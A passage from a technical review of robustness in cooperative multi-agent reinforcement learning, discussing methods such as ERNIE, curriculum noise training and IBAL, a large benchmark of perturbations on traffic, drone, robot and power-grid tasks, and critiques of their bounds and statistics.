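| Play safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each of the three disturbed cases has a different best policy, and no policy outside the table could beat it. When only the state probabilities change, following the observation earns the maximum of 1. When observations are falsified, the attacker can always report A, so the agents learn nothing about the state and can't match it more than half the time. A malicious teammate can always play the wrong letter, so the other agent earns a reward only by playing safe.

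False reports turn "follow the observation" into "always play the wrong letter", but they can't change "always play A". A malicious teammate can play B whenever the state is A, even if its original policy was "always play A". A shift in the state probabilities changes neither agent's action, so it hurts only a policy that relies on one state being likely.

A designer who insisted on a single robustness requirement covering all three perturbations would have to choose "play safe", which guarantees 0.4 but gives up 0.6 when nothing goes wrong. It also earns less than "always play A" if false observations are the only problem.

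Smaller budgets can remove the conflict. If an attacker falsifies both observations in 30% of rounds, following them still earns 0.7 on average, more than either alternative. Following the observation remains the best of the three policies until the attacker falsifies both observations in half of all rounds or the teammate is malicious in 60% of them.

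## Training one policy against several kinds of perturbation

One policy may do well against several kinds of perturbation if they are small enough. ERNIE, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains for this by making the policy smooth, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the action probabilities. If the policy controls a traffic light, a detector error shifts its input a little, and slightly faster cars produce traffic that resembles the traffic in training. In both cases a smooth policy behaves much as it would have without the disturbance. To handle malicious agents, ERNIE adds a separate penalty.

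A policy is $L$-smooth, or Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, if for any two states

$$\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s')\|_1\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in all the action probabilities, or twice the total-variation distance. A light that changes phase exactly when it counts eight cars is far from smooth, because one extra car can raise its probability of changing from 0 to 100%. If the probability instead rises by 10 percentage points per car, $L$ is 0.2 per car, and a detector error of one car shifts the probability by only 10 points.

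### Searching for the worst small error

During training, ERNIE measures how far an error within the budget $\epsilon$ could move each agent's policy:

$$R(o;\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network. For a stochastic policy, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions; for a deterministic policy, it is an ordinary distance. Training minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, summed over the agents.

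The maximum is hard to find exactly for a neural network, so the basic version of the algorithm approximates it:

1. It starts from a small non-zero error $\delta$. At zero, $D$ is at its minimum and has no slope to follow.
2. It moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that increases $D$ fastest, keeping it within the budget.
3. It repeats the second step a few times.
4. It treats the resulting $\delta$ as fixed and adjusts the policy once to reduce the loss and the penalty.

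Bukharin and colleagues found this version unstable. A small change in the policy can change the worst error completely, and MARL is already unstable because all the agents are learning at the same time. They therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the search for the worst error is the follower. The gradient then has a second term for the effect of the weights on the error that the search will find:

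$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}.$$

For example, suppose a traffic light's preference for changing phase is $\theta$ times the reported number of cars, $\delta$ is the error in that number, and $D$ is the squared change in preference, $\theta^2\delta^2$. The search starts at $\delta=0.1$ and takes one step of size 0.5 along the gradient $2\theta^2\delta$. With $\theta=1$, it arrives at $\delta=0.2$. If this error is held fixed, the gradient of $D$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0.08. But a smaller $\theta$ would also make the search's step smaller, and so reduce the error it reaches. Including this effect adds another 0.08, which doubles the gradient used to reduce $\theta$.

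The extra term adds little computing time. On the landmark task with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.1 seconds with ordinary MADDPG, 1.8 with ERNIE and 3.3 with M3DDPG.

ERNIE's attacker doesn't use the reward. It searches for errors that change the decision, whether or not the change does any harm, so unlike RMA3C's adversaries it needs no training episodes of its own. However, the penalty discourages sharp reactions even where they are right. A traffic light, for example, should respond strongly to the single input that announces an ambulance. Too much smoothing harms performance on the main task, as *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) notes, so the choice of the penalty weight $\lambda$ matters a lot. Bukharin's group suggests letting it vary with the state. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based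 Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) treat robust training as a constrained problem and adjust the weight together with the policy, so they don't have to fix it in advance. They tested this on continuous control tasks.

### A penalty for relying on one teammate

Smooth reactions to observations don't prevent a policy from relying on a teammate that may fail. For this case, ERNIE penalizes a global value function $Q$, which estimates the team's return from the state and the joint action:

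$$R^A(s,\mathbf a)=\max_{\mathbf a'}\big(Q(s,\mathbf a)-Q(s,\mathbf a')\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf a'$ may differ from $\mathbf a$ in the actions of at most $K$ agents. The algorithm tries every alternative action of every agent, keeps the one that changes $Q$ most, and repeats this until it has changed $K$ actions. In the experiments, $K=1$ was enough to improve robustness. With larger $K$, this greedy search can miss combinations. If two lights can jam the grid together but neither changes $Q$ alone, the search never tries the pair.

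A more basic problem with this penalty is that it makes only the *estimated* return depend less on any one agent. A light stuck on red still reduces the team's actual return just as much. The penalty can help only indirectly, by steering the other agents away from plans whose estimated value depends on one partner. Bukharin and colleagues do not prove any guarantee for it.

### How much the guarantee is worth

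They do prove one for false observations. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and no error is larger than $\epsilon$, the errors change the value of an $L$-smooth policy by at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof bounds the effect of errors as they accumulate over time, without assuming that the environment is smooth. In one step, an error changes the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total, and the distribution over next states by no more than that. After $t$ steps, the disturbed and undisturbed distributions differ by at most $tL\epsilon$. The discounted sum of these differences gives the bound.

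| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Bound for $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ | Largest possible difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 200 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the stated bound therefore rules out nothing, even though errors of this size move the action probabilities by at most half a percentage point. The bound is informative only if $L\epsilon$ is less than $1-\gamma$. The terms in the paper's proof add up to only half the stated bound, so the guarantee could be tightened to 1 and 100, but a guarantee that allows a loss of 100 out of 200 is still weak.

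Bukharin and colleagues extend the theorem to cooperative MARL by treating the team as one agent that chooses a joint action, but the bound is weaker for teams. If four lights each have $L=1$ and each can receive an error of 0.01, their joint action probabilities can shift by about 0.04 in total, and the bound at $\gamma=0.9$ rises from 2 to 8.

A smooth policy also has to perform well. Another of the paper's theorems shows that good smooth policies exist if nearby states have similar rewards and transition probabilities. Let $L_r$ and $L_P$ be the smoothness constants of the rewards and transitions, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. For any $\kappa>0$, there is a policy that loses at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best one and has

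$$L\le\frac{|\mathcal A|\ln|\mathcal A|}{\kappa}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

For a single agent with two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and both constants equal to 1, allowing a loss of 1 out of a possible 20 gives $\kappa=0.05$, and the theorem guarantees a policy with $L$ of about 277. The robustness bound is informative for that policy only if the observation errors are smaller than 0.0004. A trained network may be much smoother than this, but the theorems together don't guarantee a policy that is both nearly optimal and robust to errors of a realistic size. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes ERNIE as relying on sub-optimal smooth policies in smooth settings.

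The robustness theorem covers false observations only, and Bukharin's group leave changed transition kernels to later work. Their result on value functions suggests how such a theorem might look. In a smooth environment, a smooth policy has a smooth value function, with constant

$$L_V=\frac{L}{1-\gamma}+L_r+\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the new dynamics move every next state by at most a distance $d$, the policy's value changes by at most $\gamma L_Vd/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $d=0.01$ and all three constants equal to 1, this bound is 1.8. For a policy that ignored its observations, $L$ would be 0 and the bound would still be 0.9, because the remaining half comes from the environment, which training can't change. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics* addresses changed dynamics by smoothing the networks that estimate values.

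### ERNIE at the traffic lights

The main experiments use the four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid. Training lasted only five episodes of 3,000 seconds each. Bukharin and colleagues ran each algorithm five times and then tested the policies under noisy observations, different car speeds, road lengths and road networks, and five new traffic patterns with about as many cars as before. QCOMBO, a Q-learning algorithm that combines individual and global value functions, kept its reward more stable under each change with ERNIE than without it. Over ten initializations, the best runs of all the methods were equally good, and ERNIE's advantage was that it avoided bad runs.

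A simpler baseline trains with random Gaussian errors instead of searching for the worst error. It did well when the test also added Gaussian noise to the observations, but poorly when the cars changed speed. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the effects of a new speed don't resemble Gaussian noise. The baseline also draws its errors from a standard normal distribution, whereas ERNIE limits them to $\epsilon$, so the two methods' training errors differ in size as well as direction.

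The clearest figures on performance without disturbance come from COMA, an actor-critic algorithm. The table gives mean rewards, and higher is better.

| Version of COMA | Training environment | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 | −108.5 |
| ERNIE, basic search | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 | −91.7 |
| ERNIE, Stackelberg | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 | −91.7 |

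ERNIE scored 15.6 points higher than ordinary COMA even in the training environment, which complicates the claim of robustness. The Stackelberg version's lead over ordinary COMA was 21.7 points under small noise, 10.8 under large noise and 16.7 with faster cars, so much of the lead was already present without any perturbation. Under large noise, ERNIE lost more reward than ordinary COMA did. With so little training, the penalty may have helped mainly by making learning steadier. The Stackelberg update improved the score in the training environment but not in the perturbed ones.

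Whether ERNIE helped on larger grids depended on the underlying algorithm. On a six-by-six grid filled with copies of the four trained lights, it improved QCOMBO's reward from −321 to −153. With COMA, it did slightly worse than no defence, at −337 against −331, and it also did worse on the four-by-four grid.

The test of malicious behaviour adversarially changed the action of a randomly chosen traffic light 3% or 5% of the time. ERNIE-A, the version with the joint-action penalty, kept a higher reward than both baselines. The framework addresses three kinds of perturbation, but these tests apply them one at a time, and the version that faced altered actions had an extra penalty for that purpose. ERNIE also adds a setting to tune, $\lambda$, which was chosen by grid search.

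ERNIE's results against altered actions were more mixed when other researchers tested it. Lee and colleagues, who developed WALL, found that in StarCraft it won more often than undefended QMIX on average under attack, and as often without an attack. In a battle between mixed teams of nine units each, ERNIE won 93.6% of the time against learned single-agent attacks, compared with 83.0% for QMIX. With three marines, it won 60.4% of the time and QMIX won 66.5%, but both figures varied by 15 to 20 points between runs.

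### Observation noise in other tasks

Bukharin and colleagues also added observation noise to four simple tasks in which agents move around a plane, including the landmark task. ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG in all of them. M3DDPG also tolerated some of the noise, which surprised the experimenters because it prepares agents for changes in their teammates' actions rather than for noise. One possible explanation is that noise also distorts the teammates' observations and so changes their actions, which M3DDPG does protect against. In tests by Han and colleagues, however, M3DDPG did only slightly better than MADDPG under noise.

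For large teams, ERNIE has a version based on the mean-field approximation, in which an agent responds to the distribution of the other agents' states and their average action instead of to each agent separately. The attacker distorts that distribution within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. In tests with 3 to 30 agents, the mean-field version earned more reward than the ordinary algorithm and lost reward more slowly as observation noise grew.

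### Raising the noise step by step

ERNIE's agents practise in an undisturbed environment, and the errors appear only in the penalty. Agrawal and colleagues disturb the training itself, with a curriculum that starts easy and becomes harder. Rewards, observations and actions each receive noise from a truncated normal distribution, with standard deviations $\epsilon$, $\mu$ and $\nu$. For a pair of noise types, training proceeds as follows:

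1. The agents learn the task without noise.
2. The algorithm raises the first noise level and trains the agents until they succeed again.
3. It does the same with the second noise level.
4. It alternates between the two until the agents can't cope with any more of either.

Where possible, the algorithm skips noise levels that the agents can already handle. It can't do this for reward noise, because trained policies don't use rewards, so there is no way to test whether they can handle it.

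When the landmark task had only one kind of noise at a time, the curriculum raised the highest noise level at which training still worked from 9 to 47 for rewards and from 0.5 to 1.1 for observations. The gain for actions was small, since agents trained without a curriculum already coped with a noise level of 2.0.

The tests with two kinds of noise are more informative because they show what happens when disturbances coincide. The next table gives the success rates of agents trained with observation and action noise together.

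| Observation noise $\mu$ | No action noise | $\nu=1$ | $\nu=2$ | $\nu=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 80% | 60% | 26% |

The agents succeed 93% of the time under the strongest observation noise alone and 96% under the strongest action noise alone. If the two caused failures independently, the agents would succeed about 89% of the time under both. Instead they succeed 26% of the time, a drop that testing each disturbance separately would not have revealed. A likely reason is that accurate observations let an agent correct a badly executed move, and accurate moves give it time to recover from a bad observation, but with both kinds of noise it can do neither.

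Without noise, these agents still succeeded every time. Adding reward noise to the training made agents slightly less robust to observation noise. At $\mu=0.5$, agents trained with observation noise alone succeeded in all their tests, compared with 97% for those also trained with reward noise. The highest observation noise that agents could handle fell from 1.1 to about 0.7 when reward noise was added to the training. Combined training usually also lowered the tolerated noise slightly in two other tasks. Agrawal and colleagues evaluated each trained model 1,000 times, which measures chance variation between episodes but not between training runs.

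The paper's formal model allows uncertainty in rewards, observations, actions and transitions all at once, but the experiments combine at most two of these. The environments have deterministic transitions, and the curriculum never changes them. The paper gives no results for three kinds of noise together because the combination made learning difficult and reduced the final robustness. It also doesn't prove that the general model has an equilibrium. A proof would need extra conditions, since an equilibrium may not exist even when only the observations are false.

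### Attacking observations and actions together

IBAL, a 2026 method, trains a team against two disturbances in the same episode by hiding teammates from each other and replacing some of their actions. Lee and colleagues prove that a team with fixed attackers on both its observations and its actions still faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP, as it does with a fixed attacker on its observations alone, so any standard algorithm can train on it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the team will withstand a different pair of attackers, and the attackers in IBAL's own training aren't fixed, because they change as their estimates of mutual information improve.

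Both parts of the attack appear to matter. In the battle with eight marines, Lee's group removed either the observation attack or the action attack from training, then tested the teams with one marine missing. Either removal lowered the win rate substantially. But a combined attack can be too strong to learn from. Attacking larger groups of agents generally helped up to a point, after which training got worse. In one battle with five units on each side, attacking only one agent worked best.

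The same paper includes a test that disturbs observations and actions at once without using IBAL's own attack. At every step, one random agent receives Gaussian noise in its observation, and there is a 30% chance that one random agent takes a random action. The figures below are the percentages of battles won, averaged over the six StarCraft scenarios.

| Training method | No disturbance | Random observation and action errors together |
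|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 97.2 | 71.7 |
| Random observation errors only | 97.5 | 80.4 |
| Random action errors only | 97.3 | 77.5 |
| ERNIE | 97.1 | 81.1 |
| WALL | 97.7 | 85.3 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 89.1 |

IBAL had the best average although it had never trained with random errors. WALL came fairly close after training against action attacks alone, so the result doesn't show that a defence must combine both kinds of perturbation in training. The comparison should also have included a team trained with random observation and action errors together. In the smallest battle, with three marines on each side, even IBAL won only 62% of the time under the disturbance.

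Teams trained with each defence won nearly all their undisturbed battles, but with win rates so close to 100%, differences between the defences are hard to detect. On the harder foraging task, with five agents and no disturbance, QMIX succeeded 80% of the time and IBAL 83%, while a team trained against a learned observation attacker succeeded only 73% of the time.

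## Experiments that test robustness across kinds

The invented game above was designed so that each kind of perturbation has a different best policy. In trained systems, a policy that handles one kind well may also handle others. Li and colleagues tested this in a NeurIPS 2025 study by exposing the same policies to many kinds of perturbation and comparing the scores.

### Eighteen tasks and thirteen perturbations

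Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 simulated tasks with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Six tasks involve a pair of robot hands, six involve a swarm of small drones, and three involve traffic, including a five-by-five grid of traffic lights. In the other three tasks, teams of 6, 22 or 38 agents keep the voltage of an electricity grid within limits. The paper calls these environments "real-world" because they imitate real robots or use real data.

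None of the teams in the main comparison met a perturbation in training. The experimenters started from one set of default hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which stay fixed during training) and changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. Each trained team then took 27 tests: one undisturbed, 13 with a perturbation present and 13 after it had ended. With five random seeds, this makes

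$$5\times 18\times 34\times 27=82{,}620$$

experiments. The figure counts test results, and 27 of them come from each trained team. It has no separate factor for the three algorithms.

For observations, the perturbations are Gaussian noise, a gradient-based attack and a learned attack. For actions, they are random actions, a greedy attack that picks the action with the lowest estimated value, and a learned hostile policy. Each of these six comes in the two scopes mentioned earlier, with $\epsilon=0.1$ for all agents or $\epsilon=0.2$ for one. For actions, $\epsilon$ is the probability of a replacement, so the two scopes can differ greatly in the total amount of disturbance:

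| Agents in the task | Replaced actions per step, all agents at 0.1 | Replaced actions per step, one agent at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25 (traffic lights) | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 38 (largest electricity grid) | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The paper's appendix, however, gives the learned attack on a single agent's actions a probability of 1, not 0.2, which would mean the attacker controls its victim completely.

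The thirteenth condition changes the environment, and its score is the worst of 50 runs. It isn't a clean test of changed dynamics because it mixes parameters that change how the world responds, such as the size of obstacles or the maximum speed of cars, with reward settings, such as the penalty for a collision between drones. A harsher penalty lowers the score even if the drones behave the same way.

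For the voltage tasks, the appendix lists a range of 0.65 to 1.25 for the lower voltage limit and 0.705 to 1.305 for the upper one. If the experimenters drew both limits independently and uniformly, the lower would exceed the upper in about 41% of draws, and no controller could satisfy both. The worst of 50 runs would then probably come from an impossible task.

### Measuring recovery

To measure resilience, Li and colleagues let a perturbation $u$ push the system into some state $s_u$, remove the perturbation and start a new episode from there. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

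$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s_u\Big].$$

Two drone tasks illustrate how this differs from robustness. In one, two drones with slightly falsified observations reached the area of their goals but could not hold their positions. Once the errors stopped, they flew to their goals without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust. In the other, the experimenters added obstacles and made them larger, and the drones still reached their shared goal with a few minor collisions. But in the resilience test, which began close to the goal with no disturbance present, one drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and neither settled properly afterwards. These drones were robust but not resilient. (The appendix has the headings of the two cases the wrong way round.)

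In the second failure, the drones started nearer to the goal than they had in training, which made the situation unfamiliar even though it was easy. Damage had little to do with it. Resilience in this sense is close to the ability to cope with unusual starting states, and Li's group describe it as a practical form of generalization.

The score also mixes the speed of recovery with the amount of damage. Suppose that after an attack on the detectors, one team of traffic lights has 40 cars queuing and clears five a minute, while another has 10 cars queuing and clears two a minute. The first team needs eight minutes and the second five, so the second gets the better resilience score, although the first clears any given queue more than twice as fast. Starting both teams from the same queue would separate the two effects.

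A test that begins with a new episode would also miss any errors that persist in an agent's memory, because the study's software clears that memory at the start of an episode. If a traffic light has stored an hour of false counts, for example, they might mislead it for some time after the detector works again. Only the recurrent versions have this problem, because the study's default networks have no memory.

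### Lower correlations are not zero correlations

To test whether a policy that does well under one perturbation also does well under the others, Li and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the policies' scores for every pair of the 13 conditions. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The correlations were lower between conditions of different kinds (observation, action and environment) than between conditions of the same kind. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, gave $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and 14.51 for resilience, both with $p<0.001$. The correlations also differed by whether the perturbations affected one agent or all of them, with $F(1,142)=4.36$ for robustness and 7.00 for resilience.

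From this, the paper concludes that the three kinds are "uncorrelated", and so are the two scopes. The test does not support that conclusion. If the correlations averaged 0.8 within kinds and 0.5 between them, the difference could easily be significant, yet a policy that did well under false observations would still tend to do well under changed dynamics. Showing that a correlation is close to zero requires the coefficient and its margin of error. The paper plots the pairwise coefficients in a figure, but its text reports only the test results.

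Other numbers in the paper suggest that some of these correlations can't be zero. Three correlations among the same policies constrain each other:

$$r_{xy}\ \ge\ r_{xz}r_{yz}-\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}.$$

Li's group report a correlation above 0.88 between policies' undisturbed scores and their scores in a changed environment. They also describe the correlation between undisturbed scores and scores under an observation attack as high. If this second correlation were 0.8 for the same set of policies, the correlation between the changed-environment and observation-attack scores would have to be at least 0.42.

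Such a correlation can arise even if robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to another. Some of the 34 versions use extreme settings, such as a learning rate ten times the default, and a team that never learned its task scores badly in every condition. Comparing only policies with similar undisturbed scores would remove much of this effect. The raw correlations therefore probably overstate how much robustness carries over between kinds, although calling the kinds "uncorrelated" understates it.

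The significance tests also overstate the evidence. Thirteen conditions form 78 different pairs, but the degrees of freedom in the first test imply 156 values, as if each pair had been entered twice. Counting each pair once would reduce the two $F$ values to about 4.7 and 7.1. Both would still be significant, though $p$ for robustness would rise from about 0.0001 to 0.01. The second test implies 144 values, the size of a full 12-by-12 table, which repeats every pair and includes each condition's correlation with itself, which is always 1. With the 66 different pairs and the same spread, the $F$ values for scope would be about 2 and 3, below the significance threshold of about 4. Even these corrected values overstate the significance, because the test assumes independent values and pairs that share a condition are not independent.

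Another limitation is that there is only one environment condition, so we cannot tell whether two changes to the environment would affect policies more similarly than a change to the environment and a false observation would.

This analysis gives weaker support to the paper's claim that policies trained to handle action noise may fail under false observations, because no policy in the comparison was trained with action noise as a perturbation. The correlations describe how changes in learning rate, network size and similar settings affect different scores, but they don't show how a defence performs when the kind of attack changes.

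### When good teamwork stops helping

Teams that scored well without perturbations also tended to score well under mild ones, but Li and colleagues found that this link weakened as perturbations did more damage. They report $r=0.85$ for robustness and $r=0.76$ for resilience, which measure how closely the strength of the link follows the loss of performance across conditions.

Part of this pattern may arise because a severe attack squeezes the scores into a narrow range. Suppose four teams score 60, 70, 80 and 90 when undisturbed, and the attack reduces all their scores to between 10 and 12. Chance then accounts for most of the remaining differences, and the correlation with the undisturbed scores can vanish even if skill still helps a little. The practical advice holds either way, since better ordinary training would not protect these teams from the attack.

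The correlation is clearer for some kinds of perturbation than for others. For environment perturbations it was $r=0.99$ but not statistically significant, which is possible with only three data points, presumably one per algorithm. For action perturbations it was weak, at 0.37 for robustness, but rose to 0.69 when the experimenters left out MADDPG. They had a reason to treat MADDPG as an exception, but removing an algorithm after seeing the results makes the higher figure less convincing.

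The study's main finding about algorithms is that none was significantly more robust or resilient overall, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO with disturbed observations. MADDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents train with imperfect actions. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by varying the noise and measuring performance only under disturbed actions. The paper attributes MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage with disturbed observations to their centralized critic. But MADDPG's critics also take all the agents' actions as input during training, so that can't be the whole explanation.

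### Hyperparameters, with and without a defence

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter affected performance more than changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues then looked for settings that help in general. They also ran a regression to see which gains from changing one setting alone carry over when several settings change together. A weight of 1 would mean that the individual gain carries over in full, while a negative weight would mean that larger individual gains went with smaller combined gains.

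| Change | On its own | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
| The critic learns faster than the actor | Helps | 0.78 |
| PopArt off (it rescales the critic's targets) | Helps | 2.05 |
| Leaky ReLU (lets a small signal through for negative inputs) | Helps | −0.24 |
| GAE off (it smooths estimates of how good an action was) | Helps | −0.57 |
| All agents share one policy network | Hurts on average | 0.89 |

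All five weights differ significantly from zero. The paper recommends leaky ReLU and switching GAE off even though both have negative weights, which it does not mention. Sharing a network hurt on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs. Other results also varied by task. In two simulated walking and running tasks, switching GAE off reduced MAPPO's undisturbed score from 12,256 to 8,253 and from 19,273 to 6,629.

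The recommendations also include early stopping. The experimenters regularly tested each team during training and kept the version with the highest sum of undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. The benefit is partly a result of this selection, because the chosen version can't score lower on that sum than the final one if the same tests are used to select and compare them. Robustness rose by 13.6% on average, compared with less than 3% for each of the other two measures. A city using this method would also need to know in advance which perturbations to test for.

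With the best settings for each task, undisturbed performance rose by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. Picking the best of many settings produces some apparent gain even if they are all equally good. With 20 equally good settings and random variation of 10 points, the best would look about 19 points better than average.

The experimenters retrained ERNIE, the defence that trains policies to respond smoothly, with the settings they had selected for undefended algorithms. Undisturbed performance was 89.4% higher than with ERNIE's default settings, robustness 65.8% higher and resilience 83.0% higher. These were new training runs, so luck in the original selection can't explain the whole gain. The result shows that badly chosen settings can make a defence perform poorly, but the experiment doesn't measure how much ERNIE adds to a well-tuned team without a defence.

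The percentages need care because the study measures them against the progress made in default training:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

If an untrained team scores −100 and default training raises this to −50, a further 5 points count as a 10% gain. If default training only raises the score to −95, the same 5 points count as a 100% gain. ERNIE's larger percentages may therefore reflect a weaker starting point. In one task, changing one setting altered robustness by 1,123%, most likely because the denominator was small.

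### The conflict over EIR-MAPPO

To support its claim that the kinds are unrelated, the 2025 study cites EIR-MAPPO, which trains agents to form beliefs about hostile teammates. Li and colleagues write there that its policies are robust to disturbed actions but "remain vulnerable to observation uncertainties". The original EIR-MAPPO paper by Li and colleagues, which shares six authors with the 2025 study, found instead that the method stayed robust under false observations, which it had never met in training. RMAAC, from He and colleagues' work on state uncertainty, was the method whose robustness did not carry over, as it withstood false observations but not hostile actions.

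| | EIR-MAPPO paper | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two-state game, foraging, one StarCraft battle | 18 tasks with robots, traffic and electricity grids |
| Agents under attack | One | One or all |
| Errors in observations | Adversarial, up to 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 | Random, greedy or learned, 0.2 for one agent or 0.1 for all |
| Disturbed actions | All actions of one agent | Mostly 10% or 20% of an agent's actions |
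| Tested EIR-MAPPO and RMAAC | Yes | No |

The 2025 study did not run EIR-MAPPO, so it has no result of its own to compare with the earlier one. It may have confused the direction of the failure, since the cited paper does contain a defence that did not carry over, or it may be referring to unpublished results.

The earlier finding makes sense because an attacker who replaces every action of one agent can make it do anything, including whatever a false observation would make it do. For a fixed team, the worst takeover of an agent therefore does at least as much harm as false observations given to that agent alone, and EIR-MAPPO trained for such takeovers. Training against false observations doesn't necessarily protect against takeovers, because a hostile agent can take actions that no false observation would trigger.

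This argument fails if all the agents receive false observations. The teammates who should compensate for the victim would then be victims too, and the beliefs EIR-MAPPO relies on would come from false data. The EIR-MAPPO paper did not test this case, so its policies could well be vulnerable to it. Such a weakness would reflect the number of agents perturbed as much as the kind of perturbation.

The comparison with RMAAC also has a weakness, because the test errors in the two-state game were 4 to 20 times larger than the training limit. RMAAC trained with errors of up to 0.5 in the other games, but in this one the experimenters had to lower the limit to 0.05 for the agents to learn at all. The evidence for EIR-MAPPO supports only the conclusion that, in three small tasks, preparing for one hostile teammate also helped against false observations given to one agent.

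Lee and colleagues' StarCraft tests of IBAL, described earlier, allow a rough estimate of how much protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. Under gradient attacks on observations, training against these attacks raised the win rate by 23 percentage points. WALL, which trained against attacks on actions, raised it by 15, about 65% as much. Under Wolfpack attacks on actions, WALL gained 52 points and the team trained on false observations gained 21, about 40% as much.

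Protection carried over in both directions between action and observation perturbations, but better from actions to observations, as with EIR-MAPPO and RMAAC. The estimate rests on one defence of each kind in one game, and the attacks' budgets aren't comparable, so the size of the asymmetry means little. Still, these policies had actually trained against one kind of perturbation, so their results show that such training can help against another.

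### Failures when nothing is disturbed

A team may also fail with accurate observations, familiar dynamics and no faulty agent, simply because its members don't fit together in some situation. Unless a tester knows how often this happens, a perturbation may get the blame for it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to find such situations. Their method, DisQ, is for agents that each estimate the future reward of their actions, known as Q-values. Agents with a shared reward should roughly agree on how much the team will earn, so DisQ looks for starting states in which they disagree:

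$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o^i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o^j,a)\Big|.$$

DisQ measures the gap between the total rewards that different agents' networks predict. If one traffic light's network predicts 100 and another's predicts 20, the gap is 80. DisQ measures this gap in 25 ordinary starting states, sets a threshold that about a tenth of states should exceed, and runs only the episodes whose starting state has a gap above that threshold. Computing the gap takes one pass through each agent's network, which requires much less computation than simulating an episode.

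Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell within roughly the worst 5% of randomly chosen episodes. One of their tasks has a speaker that can't move and a listener that must find the right landmark. With separately trained agents, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes (5%). DisQ combined with a genetic algorithm, which creates new starting states from those with the lowest rewards, found 1,008 in 4,444 (23%).

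DisQ didn't help everywhere. In a landmark task with three agents and a shared network, choosing random starting states by their gap led to *fewer* failures than choosing them without using the gap. Agents can also disagree for good reasons. If light 1 has a long queue that light 2 can't observe, their forecasts should differ even if they work together perfectly. A low reward doesn't prove bad coordination either, since some starting states are hard for any team. The method also doesn't suit standard MAPPO, whose agents usually share a critic that has no separate value for each action.

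The search for starting states may be the most useful part of DisQ for robustness tests. The drones that overshot their goal failed because of where they started, and a tester could look for more such starting states instead of waiting for a perturbation to produce them.

### What a fair test has to report

To test fairly whether protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to others, an experiment needs teams trained against each kind and a well-tuned team without a defence, all tested on every kind. Each kind should include at least two conditions, so that differences between kinds can be compared with differences within them. Changes to the reward need a separate category, because otherwise a lower score caused by a harsher penalty will look like worse behaviour.

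Testing the effect of scope, the number of agents perturbed, requires two comparisons, one with the same budget per agent and one with the same total budget. On the grid of 25 traffic lights, replacing 20% of one light's actions amounts to 0.2 replaced actions per step. Spreading that total evenly over all the lights replaces 0.8% of each light's actions. If a team copes when one light is perturbed but fails when the same total is spread over all 25, the number of affected agents matters. If 10% of every light's actions are replaced, as in the 2025 study, the total rises to 2.5 per step, and this larger total could just as well be the cause of a failure.

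Researchers should test attacks at several strengths, since which of two policies is more robust can change as the attack gets stronger. At each strength, they should report what the attacker knows and how long it trained. Learned attackers should train against the fully trained team. Comparing the attack with random errors of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices.

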